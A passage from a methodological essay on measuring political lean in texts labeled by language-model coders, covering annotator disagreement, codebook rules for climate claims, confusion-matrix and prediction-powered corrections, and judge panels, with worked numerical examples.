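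Chalkidis used three judges, which agreed least on the war between Russia and Ukraine and on climate change. Both topics are politically charged, but ambiguous phrases such as "the severity of climate change" could have caused the disagreement, so it isn't evidence that any judge favored a side.

In the documents that Ceron and colleagues used, the two coders agreed more on environmental protection than on any other policy, so climate change also isn't a difficult topic in every study. A chatbot's careful summary of the debate is harder to place between two poles than an article that demands lower emissions, which is easy to code as support for environmental protection. Low agreement on a topic may therefore come from the kind of text or the wording of the question.

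Chalkidis also compared the labels of one judge, DeepSeek, with the majority vote. This kind of comparison overstates a judge's reliability when the judge's own vote counts toward the majority. Suppose three judges choose between two labels. Two of them are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, so they agree with each other on 68 percent of answers. The third chooses at random. It matches the other two on half of the answers where they agree, and its vote decides the majority on the 32 percent where the other two disagree, so it agrees with the majority 66 percent of the time.

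A fairer comparison would leave out the judge's own vote. Even then, the majority isn't a reference label, and an outvoted judge may be right.

### One human check for all topics

Timoneda also compared the two judges with one person, who coded 700 classifications from the audit. The person's scores correlated with the judges' at 0.74, and 78 percent were within one point of the judges' scores. Weighted kappa was 0.71.

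The judges agreed more closely with each other than with the human coder. Shared errors among the judges could explain this, but so could inconsistent scoring by the human coder. If the judges' errors were fully independent, correlations of 0.92 between the judges and 0.74 with the human coder would imply that slightly under 60 percent of the variance in the human coder's scores reflected real differences between answers. A second human coder would have helped show whether that is plausible, although human labels are also open to dispute.

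Timoneda reports this comparison for all topics together. The 78 percent could mean 78 percent on every topic, or 82 percent on five topics and 58 percent on the sixth. In the second case, the results on the sixth topic would be much less trustworthy, especially if most of the errors there went in one direction. Similarly, Abboud and colleagues randomly chose only about 25 pairs of answers about international conflicts, too few to divide by country.

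Timoneda's 700 labels are enough for a rough breakdown by topic and side. If they were spread evenly over the six topics, counting gun control, each topic would have about 117 labels, or about 58 per side. A recall near 0.90 would then have a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference in recall between the two sides would have a standard error of 5 or 6 points. This is too imprecise to detect a 5-point gap but would usually reveal a 20-point gap. Ceron and colleagues come closest to such a breakdown, but they report accuracy by policy for one coder and by side for another, and never by side within a policy.

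## Disputes over which label is correct

Every error rate in a stance study measures how often a model's labels differ from the reference labels. If the annotators who set the reference labels misread one side's texts, a model that reads those texts correctly will look biased, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will look accurate.

Suppose a set has 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing texts, and the annotators mislabel 20 mild right-wing texts as left-wing. The reference labels then show 120 left-wing texts and 80 right-wing ones. A coder that labels every text correctly has a recall of 100/120, or 0.83, on the left and 1.00 on the right, so it appears to miss left-wing texts. A coder that repeats the annotators' mistakes has a recall of 1.00 on both sides but reports a net lean of +0.20 for a balanced set.

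This objection applies to nearly every comparison of recall by side. How much it matters depends on how strongly annotators' politics affect their labels.

### Annotators' politics and vague sentences

*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found significant differences between the labels of annotators with different political identities, for both American images and Dutch texts. But a significant difference can be small. For *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), Luo, Card and Jurafsky collected eight labels for each of 2,050 statements from American news. Annotators decided whether each statement agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward the target "Climate change/global warming is a serious concern". Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree", and less likely by a similar factor to choose "disagree". Luo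 and colleagues had expected this direction because skeptics may be more likely to read a sentence as exaggerating the threat.

In the final labels, 38 percent of the statements agreed with the target and 20 percent disagreed. Replacing all the other annotators with Republicans would therefore shift net agreement by only about 3 points, whereas the average gaps between left and right in Ng and colleagues' two sets of tweets were 20 points or more.

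Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Whose truth is it anyway?* They wrote clear and vague versions of the same party statements and showed them to 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and 2,000 in the United States in 2023, all volunteers from online panels. They preregistered the Dutch experiment, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, but the American replication had no preregistration of its own.

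Each participant saw either clear or vague sentences, and either the party's name or "X" in its place. Two of the four American issues were immigration and taxes:

| Clear | Vague |
|---|---|
| "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult." | "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders." |
| "Democrats say we should implement a wealth tax for the richest Americans." | "Democrats say the tax system should be implemented differently." |

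Participants labeled the party as in favor, against or having no stance, or said they didn't know. Under a strict rule, the correct answer to every vague sentence was "no stance". A lenient rule, which the researchers added after the preregistration, also accepted "in favor" or "against" for three of the four vague sentences.

Ideology had almost no overall effect on whether participants answered correctly. The researchers measured each participant's distance from the party on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. In the Netherlands, each additional point of distance raised the chance of a correct answer under the strict rule by 0.2 percentage points, so the maximum distance would raise it by only 2 percentage points. Three other measures of ideology also showed no bias.

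The vague sentences produced some differences, but not consistent ones. Under the strict rule, Dutch participants far from the party were correct about 40 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those close to it. Under the lenient rule, Americans far from the party did about 5 points worse than those close to it. People who knew more about politics were more often correct in the Netherlands but less often correct in the United States.

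Vagueness had a much larger effect. In an exploratory analysis, about 85 percent of participants inferred a stance from a vague sentence when they saw the party's name, and 80 percent when they didn't. The strict rule counts all of these answers as mistakes, while the lenient rule accepts many of them. The choice of rule therefore affects the reference labels more than the annotators' politics do, at least for these few short sentences. Some of the "mistakes" may also come from the question, which as printed asks for the party's position without naming a target. A participant who answered "against" to the vague sentence about taxes may reasonably have meant that the Democrats oppose the current tax system.

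The same ambiguity may affect results on language models. The three models in *Two Wrongs, No Right* chose "none" for many abortion tweets that human annotators had labeled "against". If some of those tweets were vague, the annotators may have inferred a stance while the models followed something closer to the strict rule. People would need to relabel the tweets under both rules to measure how much of the disagreement this explains.

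### When one side is less explicit

Language models also disagree with human labels more often on texts whose stance people disagree about. Li and Conrad (2024), in *Advancing Annotation of Stance in Social Media Posts*, showed this with 1,000 tweets about adding a citizenship question to the 2020 US census. Ten crowd workers rated each tweet from −50 (its author strongly opposed the question) to +50 (strongly favored it). A tweet counted as "favor" if its average rating was above 17, "oppose" if it was below −17, and "neutral" otherwise.

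Li and Conrad used the standard deviation of a tweet's ten ratings as a sign of how implicit the tweet was. They then compared the human labels with those from GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, the two best of eight models, all now outdated. The odds that a model agreed with the human label fell by about a third with each 10-point increase in standard deviation.

The workers disagreed more about opposing tweets (average standard deviation 22.7) than about favorable ones (19.8). The models also did worse on opposing tweets. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.86 on "favor" and 0.61 on "oppose", while Llama had 0.90 and 0.72. Li and Conrad attribute this to the less explicit wording of the opposing tweets.

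The regression suggests that implicit wording explains only a small part of the gap. A 2.9-point difference in standard deviation would lower agreement with the human labels by about 3 percentage points. The true effect may be larger, since disagreement among workers is a crude measure of implicitness. F1 also depends on how many tweets have each label, so the gap in F1 doesn't reflect difficulty alone.

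Averaging the ratings can also create apparent model errors. If six workers rate a tweet −40 and four rate it +20, the average is −16 and the reference label is "neutral", although most workers saw clear opposition. A model that answers "oppose" is then marked wrong. If workers disagree more about one side's tweets, these apparent errors are more common on that side.

Still, implicit wording can produce unequal error in a coder with no political preference. If the coder does equally well on both sides' explicit texts, and equally well on both sides' implicit ones, then

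left recall − right recall = (implicit share on the right − implicit share on the left) × (recall on explicit texts − recall on implicit texts)

Suppose that 30 percent of right texts and 10 percent of left texts are ironic or otherwise implicit, and that the coder's recall is 0.95 on explicit texts and 0.55 on implicit ones. Recall is then 0.08 lower on the right (0.20 × 0.40). In a balanced set, the offset is +0.04 if the coder labels the missed texts neutral, and +0.08 if the coder takes irony literally and assigns them to the opposite side.

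One side may express its stance less explicitly than the other. Li and Conrad cite research suggesting that Trump's supporters tended to understate their support in 2016, and they expect people to use coded language for views that others may condemn. A researcher can test whether this explains the unequal errors by comparing the two sides' recall separately for explicit and implicit texts. If the errors come from implicit texts, examples of irony in the prompt might help, while an instruction to be politically fair probably wouldn't.

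*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels of news articles. On strongly partisan topics, both sets of labels linked an article's sentiment to its perceived ideology in the same direction. On election coverage, where the partisan signal was weak, models without extra training showed a link that the human labels did not. The paper attributes this link to a shortcut in the models, because training them on human labels weakened it. But such training would pull the models toward the human labels even if those labels were wrong.

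### Climate change and settled facts

"The global warming debate is over" was among the sentences that most divided Luo and colleagues' annotators, who gave it all three labels. A climate scientist might say it to mean that the evidence is conclusive, while a skeptic might say it to complain that nobody will listen. The target, that global warming is "a serious concern", is also ambiguous because it combines a factual claim about warming with a judgment of its importance.

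Even a plain statement such as "human activity is warming the planet" is hard to code. Scientists overwhelmingly accept it, but in the United States it is associated with one party. A codebook could treat it as a left-wing position, as a neutral fact, or as a default that counts as a position only when the text argues for it.

Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 answers about climate change, each of which fits one description:

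| Content of the answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Argues for stronger climate policy | 20 |
| Argues against stronger climate policy | 20 |
| Argues that human activity is warming the planet | 20 |
| Mentions human-caused warming without arguing for it | 30 |
| Disputes human-caused warming | 4 |
| None of these | 6 |

The net lean depends on the rule, even if the coder applies it perfectly:

| Codebook rule | Left | Right | Net lean |
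|---|---|---|---|
| Position: accepting the consensus is left, disputing it is right | 70 | 24 | +0.46 |
| Unargued default: accepting it is left only if the answer argues for it | 40 | 24 | +0.16 |
| Neutral fact: accepting it is neutral, disputing it is right | 20 | 24 | −0.04 |
| Policy only: factual claims are neutral either way | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the coder follows the position rule but the annotators followed the neutral-fact rule, the coder appears to have labeled 50 neutral answers "left". A researcher would find a leftward error of 0.50 that comes only from the difference in instructions.

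Each rule has a drawback. Under the position rule, a chatbot could move its score closer to zero by disputing well-established science. The neutral-fact rule counts every denial as right-wing but doesn't count accepting the consensus as left-wing. Under the default rule, the result depends on how the question is asked, because "Are humans causing global warming?" is more likely to prompt an argument about the cause of warming than "How should cities prepare for floods?" The policy-only rule doesn't count denial.

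The best solution is probably to treat the factual claim and the policy as separate targets and report the results for each. An answer that accepts human-caused warming but opposes a carbon tax would then get one label for each target.

AI companies face the same choice when they decide how a chatbot should answer. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Under this policy, Claude can state the consensus on warming as a fact but should give several views on a carbon tax. The policy doesn't settle who decides whether a consensus exists. Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

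People also dispute which side a stance belongs to. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* criticizes a report that treated support for banning labor unions and for conquering territory to obtain resources as right-wing answers. The post argues that most Republicans would reject both, so a chatbot that rejects them isn't showing a left-wing bias. If 10 of 100 questions had this flaw, a chatbot that rejected all ten proposals would have 10 percentage points added to its share of left-wing answers, even if every stance was coded correctly.

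### What the proposed remedies leave unresolved

Researchers can recruit annotators from both sides so that one group's reading doesn't determine the labels. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simpler task in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, where crowd workers decided whether posts from Russian disinformation accounts were political. Individual workers correctly classified 69 to 73 percent of posts from accounts targeting liberals and 83 to 84 percent of posts from accounts targeting conservatives. Making panels of two or three politically mixed more than doubled their odds of a correct decision. When panels also applied Twitter's written policy, their accuracy was 92 percent for the accounts targeting liberals and 94 percent for those targeting conservatives.

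These results are less convincing than they look. According to the published description, a panel called a post political if any member did, so panels should find more of the political posts than individuals do. But recall fell from about 0.7 for individuals to about 0.4 for panels, so the description or the calculation may be wrong. The reference labels also came from just two experts, so the original objection still applies. Using a mixed panel also requires choosing its political makeup. Luo and colleagues' annotators were 46 percent Democrats and 21 percent Republicans, but equal numbers would only define the correct reading as a compromise between two American parties.

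Publishing results separately for each group of annotators avoids that compromise. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) does this for Hall and his coauthors' study of perceived slant, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models. Raters from both parties perceived a left lean, so Republican raters alone can't account for it. But when the groups disagree, separate figures don't show which group is right. If a coder's recall gap is 2 points against Democrats' labels and 12 points against Republicans', each figure accurately describes the coder's disagreement with that group. Weighting the labels to match the population, another option in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, treats the average citizen's reading as correct.

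Van der Velden and colleagues distinguish research on what an author expressed, which needs one definition and trained annotators, from research on how an audience understood the text, where differences between readers are part of the result. Most chatbot audits make claims about the chatbot's answers, so they need a written coding rule. The rule should cover vague sentences, irony and settled facts, and the auditor can recalculate the political lean under other reasonable rules. A written rule makes labels more consistent but doesn't show that the rule is fair, and coders can still apply it differently, as Anthropic found when GPT-5 and Claude graded the same answers with the same instructions.

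Swap tests don't require reference labels, but they can't determine how to code a claim about the climate. "Human activity is warming the planet" contains no name to swap, and reversing the claim changes whether it is true as well as which political side it is associated with.

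## Measuring and correcting unequal error

Once an auditor has written a coding rule, people can apply it to a sample of the texts. Their labels allow the auditor to estimate the coder's errors and correct the totals:

1. For each target, draw texts at random until there are enough from each side, for example 200.
2. Have people label these texts under the written rule, without seeing the coder's labels.
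3. Make a separate confusion matrix for each target.
4. Use each matrix to correct the coder's totals for that target, and report an interval that includes the uncertainty in the matrix.

Fang and colleagues similarly advise researchers to stratify the hand-labeled texts by any subgroups they plan to compare. They also warn against using these texts in prompts or training, which would make the coder look more accurate than it is. To save time, they suggest having a strong language model propose labels for people to verify. That is risky here, because people may accept a plausible but wrong label, and the check would then miss errors that the labeling model shares with the coder.

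Nobody knows a text's true side before labeling it, so finding 200 texts from a rare side can take a long time. The auditor can speed this up by drawing more of the texts that the coder placed on that side, but must then weight the results. Suppose a coder labels 900 texts left and 100 right, and people check 100 from each group:

| | Truly left | Truly right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 checked texts coded left | 90 | 10 |
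| 100 checked texts coded right | 20 | 80 |

Each checked text in the first row stands for nine texts in the collection, so recall has to be weighted. The collection has about 810 + 20 = 830 left texts and 90 + 80 = 170 right ones, which makes recall 810/830, or 0.98, on the left and 80/170, or 0.47, on the right. Without weights, recall would appear to be 90/110, or 0.82, on the left and 80/90, or 0.89, on the right, wrongly suggesting that it is higher on the right.

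### Inverting the error rates

With two labels, the auditor can solve the earlier formula for the true lean. As before, *a* is the fraction of left texts coded right and *b* is the fraction of right texts coded left:

true lean = [observed lean − (b − a)] / (1 − a − b)

If the observed lean is +0.10, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, this gives (0.10 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0. Rogan and Gladen published the equivalent formula for shares in 1978. Lee et al. and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language-model judges.

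The corrected lean is only as precise as the estimates of *a* and *b*. With 200 validation texts per side, its standard error is

√[0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200] / 0.80 = 0.037

The 95 percent interval is therefore about ±0.07 before counting sampling error in the answers. With 1,000 answers, sampling error widens it to ±0.11. An auditor would need about 2,600 texts per side to limit the validation sample's contribution to ±0.02.

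Lee and colleagues propose choosing the split of validation labels adaptively to shorten the interval. In this example, the best split of 400 texts, about 150 left and 250 right, would shorten it by only 3 percent.

An auditor can also calculate the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a nonpolitical task, where GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new error rates. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. A chatbot audit with many answers to each question should likewise resample whole questions.

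Correction works badly when the coder is poor, because the formula divides by (1 − a − b), which shrinks as the error rates rise. Fiedler warns that the interval can then widen sharply. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.45, the denominator is 0.20, and 200 validation texts per side would give an interval of nearly ±0.50. The formula can also produce impossible results. If a coder with a = 0.05 and b = 0.15 labels 3 percent of a collection as right, the corrected share of right texts is (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.80, or −2.5 percent. This may be due to sampling error or to a difference in the coder's error rates between the collection and the validation sample.

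With a neutral label, the auditor needs the whole confusion matrix. If M contains the rates in each row, so that each row adds up to 1, then

true shares = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ × coded shares

where Mᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose that the coder from the first section's confusion matrix labels a new collection 50 percent left, 30 percent neutral and 20 percent right. The formula gives true shares of 48.4, 26.3 and 25.3 percent, which reduces the net lean from +0.30 to +0.23.

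### Why a pooled matrix can make things worse

Suppose that a coder has a = 0.05 and b = 0.15 on texts about one politician and a = 0.15 and b = 0.05 on texts about another, and that both sets of texts are balanced. An auditor who validates the coder on an even mix of the two will estimate a = b = 0.10, which implies no offset. The pooled correction then just divides each observed lean by 0.80:

| | First politician | Second politician |
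|---|---|---|
| True lean | 0 | 0 |
| Observed lean | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Corrected with the pooled matrix | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Corrected with separate matrices | 0 | 0 |

The pooled correction increases the false difference between the politicians from 0.20 to 0.25. It gives the right lean for the whole collection only when the mix of targets matches that of the validation sample.

Estimating a separate matrix for each target and side requires many human labels. With 200 validation texts per side for each of ten targets, an auditor would need 4,000 labels. An auditor who cannot collect that many could study fewer targets or report only an overall lean.

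The same problem occurs when an auditor reuses one matrix for several chatbots. Fiedler notes that this is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on every chatbot's answers, which was not true of the judges in his biology example.

### A correction applied to Reddit comments

Oded (2026) used an inverse confusion matrix in a study of the Israel-Gaza war, *Whose Side Are You On? Measuring Stance at Scale for Reddit Discourse Analysis*. (Osman and colleagues wrote a different paper with the same main title.) One trained annotator labeled 1,057 Reddit comments, of which 309 were pro-Israel, 462 pro-Palestinian and 286 undefined. GPT-4o mini then labeled about 38,000 more. Oded used these labels to train a simpler classifier, which coded 2.7 million comments from October 2023 to May 2025.

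In the annotator's sample, the classifier labeled 40 of the 309 pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian (12.9 percent) and 30 of the 462 pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel (6.5 percent). The gap between these rates is almost three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Oded corrected the average characteristics of each side's comments, leaving the number of comments on each side uncorrected. Misclassified comments mix the two groups, so each group's observed average is a blend of both true averages. Inverting the matrix separates them. The gaps below are the pro-Israel average minus the pro-Palestinian average:

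| Characteristic | Observed gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Net score (upvotes minus downvotes) | +5.26 | +6.78 |
| Toxicity | −0.041 | −0.053 |
| Emotionality | −0.054 | −0.070 |

All three gaps grew by 29 percent. With two groups, this method multiplies every gap by the same factor, whatever the comments contain. It could never have removed or reversed a gap, so it is a weak test of the findings.

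Oded says the method assumes that error rates were stable over the 20 months and that errors are unrelated to the characteristic under study. It also amplifies noise in the matrix. He therefore treats the observed gap as a lower bound and the corrected gap as an upper bound. These bounds fail if errors are related to that characteristic. For example, if the classifier mislabels mainly toxic pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian, the true toxicity gap could be smaller than the observed one.

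Oded acknowledges another limit, the use of a single annotator. The matrix measures agreement with one person's reading, and nobody checked how often a second person would agree with it.

Another problem is that the matrix covers only the two opposing sides and omits neutral comments. The classifier labeled 69 percent of all comments undefined, compared with 27 percent in the annotator's sample. If it wrongly assigned a side to 5 percent of 1.85 million neutral comments, those comments would make up about 11 percent of all the comments it assigned to a side.

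Correcting the counts might have changed the results more. The classifier labeled 440,587 comments pro-Israel and 407,135 pro-Palestinian, so 52 percent of the comments with a side were pro-Israel. Ignoring neutral comments, the two error rates give a corrected share of

(0.520 − 0.065) / (1 − 0.129 − 0.065) = 0.56

The pro-Israel lead would grow from 4 to about 13 percentage points. This calculation is rough, but it casts some doubt on Oded's description of the two sides' volumes as similar.

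### Correcting the average with a random subset

Two newer methods correct an average without estimating error rates for each side. Both combine a coder's labels for a large collection with human labels for a random subset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) describe the other, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

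Give each left text a score of +1, each neutral text 0 and each right text −1, so that the average score is the net lean. In their simplest form, both methods estimate it as

corrected lean = coder's average on all texts + average of (human score − coder's score) on the hand-labeled texts

Suppose a coder scores left answers +1 and right answers −1, and reports an average lean of +0.10 for 10,000 answers. People label a random sample of 400 and disagree with the coder on 40. Ten of those answers were coded right but are really left, so each needs a correction of +2. The other 30 were coded left but are really right, so each needs a correction of −2. The average correction across the sample is (20 − 60) / 400 = −0.10, which brings the lean to 0.

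The 95 percent interval is about ±0.06. The 400 human labels alone would give ±0.10, and the matrix method would give ±0.08 with the same number of labels.

The formula works even if the coder's errors depend on topic, target or irony, because a random subset contains these texts in roughly the right proportions. But it corrects only the average for the collection the subset came from. An auditor who wants to measure the lean of each politician or chatbot still needs hand-labeled texts for each one. An auditor can reuse a confusion matrix on a new collection if the error rates stay the same.

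Design-based supervised learning also handles unequal sampling and regressions. It first trains a statistical model on the human labels to predict the correct label from the coder's label and other information. To avoid overfitting, it predicts each text's label with a model trained on other texts. It then gives every text a corrected score:

corrected score = predicted score + (R / π) × (human score − predicted score)

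R is 1 if a person labeled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the text's chance of being selected for human labeling. In the example above, π is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04. If the prediction repeats the coder's label, a text that the coder labels left and a person labels right gets a score of 1 + 25 × (−2) = −49. Scores this extreme for single texts still give a correct average because each hand-labeled text represents 25 texts.

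The researcher can then use these scores in a regression, for example to compare parties. The researcher must know π, the probability that a text is sampled for human coding, and it must be above zero for every text. An auditor can therefore sample texts from a rare side more heavily, but leaving disputed texts out of the human sample makes their π zero, which breaks the method.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a setting, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the coder. For an average,

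estimate = human average + λ × (coder's average on all texts − coder's average on the hand-labeled texts)

The estimate uses only human labels when λ is 0 and matches the earlier formula when λ is 1. The method chooses λ from the data to make the estimate more precise. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions don't improve precision, but the estimate remains valid as long as the researcher generates them independently of the data used in the analysis. A researcher who used the hand-labeled texts to improve the prompt would need new hand-labeled texts for the analysis.

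Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 existing datasets, using Flan-UL2, an older open model, as the coder. The goal was to estimate the share of texts in each category with 100 human labels. The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points:

| Task | Coder's accuracy | Error, coder alone | Error, human labels alone | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
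| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The combined estimate was better than human labels alone on all four tasks, but the gain was tiny when the coder was poor. On the emotion task, the uncorrected coder had the smallest error, but its 95 percent intervals contained the true share only 67 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the combined method.

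Neither method can correct biased human labels. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the accuracy of the human labels, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem.

### How often coding errors change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how labeling errors affect research findings. It defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a false conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of choices such as which model or prompt to use.

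One study used 18 models, with several prompts each, to repeat 37 labeling tasks from social science, including stance on tweets and the ideology of party manifestos. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more economically right-wing statements than Labour ones. For each, it compared the conclusion from the models' labels with the one from human labels.

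| Model | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 29% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 31% | 53% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the last two columns cover hypotheses where they showed one. The overall risk is the average of the false-positive rate and the combined rate of missed and reversed effects. These models are all old, so newer ones may do better.

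The false positives suggest that the models' errors differed between the groups. Random labels produced false positives in only 8 percent of cases, because random errors rarely create a difference between groups. Even the best models produced them in about 26 percent. Some of these were borderline, so a few changed labels could make a nearly significant difference significant. But the rate also stayed high for hypotheses far from the significance threshold.

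Choosing a model and prompt after seeing the results makes false findings much easier to produce. For 68 percent of the real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their choices in advance and report every combination they try.

They also tested ways to use human labels. Replacing some model labels with human ones, without further correction, still gave false positives in 30 to 38 percent of cases. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably. A related method, confidence-driven inference, reached the intended rate of 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. It has humans label more of the texts that the model seems likely to get wrong, then corrects for this selection. However, these correction methods raised the rate of missed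 effects by up to 60 percentage points.

That increase makes the corrections look worse than they are. The conclusions that counted as correct often came from thousands of human labels, and a valid analysis with only 100 labels will miss many of those effects. The uncorrected analysis misses fewer partly because it reports too many differences.

With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any correction method. Egami and colleagues found that adding model labels improved estimates, but usually only slightly, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. An auditor with 1,000 human labels and a mediocre model coder may gain little from the model's labels.

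Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed. Models may make more errors on such texts, so the risk in an unfiltered collection could be higher than they reported.

### Judge panels, prompts and fine-tuning

An auditor can take a majority vote of several judges, which removes errors that the judges make independently but keeps errors they share. Suppose each of three judges misreads 5 percent of left texts and 15 percent of right texts. All three misread the same 10 percent of right texts, which are ironic, and their other errors are independent.

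| | One judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Left texts misread | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Right texts misread | 15.0% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Offset | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The panel's vote removes about 4 points of error from each side, so the panel is more accurate but the offset is unchanged. If all the errors were independent, the offset would fall to about +0.05.

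Egami and colleagues treat an average over several models or prompts as another uncorrected label, and note that their method can use any number of such labels. A panel of models or prompts is therefore best used as an input to a correction, where its higher accuracy makes the corrected estimate more precise.

Changing the prompt does not reliably correct unequal error. Ng and colleagues asked models to reason about political bias, but this did not make them more even-handed. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, whether the prompt was detailed and whether it contained examples accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in wrong conclusions. That may understate the effect of prompts, since the analysis treated label accuracy as a separate factor. A better prompt can still help by raising accuracy, but the auditor has to measure the errors again afterwards.

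Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on labeled examples, has better evidence behind it. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) tested it on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They tuned separate models for each politician on 250 hand-labeled tweets and compared the models' scores with human scores on other tweets. GPT-4o was most accurate after tuning, though the advantage over detailed prompts was often not statistically significant. Tuning helped most when a tweet mentioned both politicians.

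Griswold and colleagues report results by target, but mainly as correlations, which don't detect a constant offset. A coder that subtracts 0.3 from every Trump score would have the same correlation as one that subtracts nothing. On tweets by members of Congress, GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt had a correlation of 0.80 for Biden and 0.88 for Trump. For ordinary users' tweets, the difference between the targets was not significant.

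The difference in Congress may partly reflect the reference labels. Griswold and colleagues assumed that members always support their own party's candidate and oppose the other's. A Republican's tweet congratulating Biden on winning would therefore be labeled "against" him, so a coder that read it correctly would be marked wrong.

In the same study, fine-tuning models on these party-based labels improved GPT's results on ordinary users' tweets. Such labels are an easy way to get thousands of training examples, but a model could learn to treat a party's typical language as a stance and misread people who disagree with their own party. After fine-tuning, or after counterfactual calibration with rewritten tweets, the auditor needs a new confusion matrix for each target, based on texts the model has not seen.
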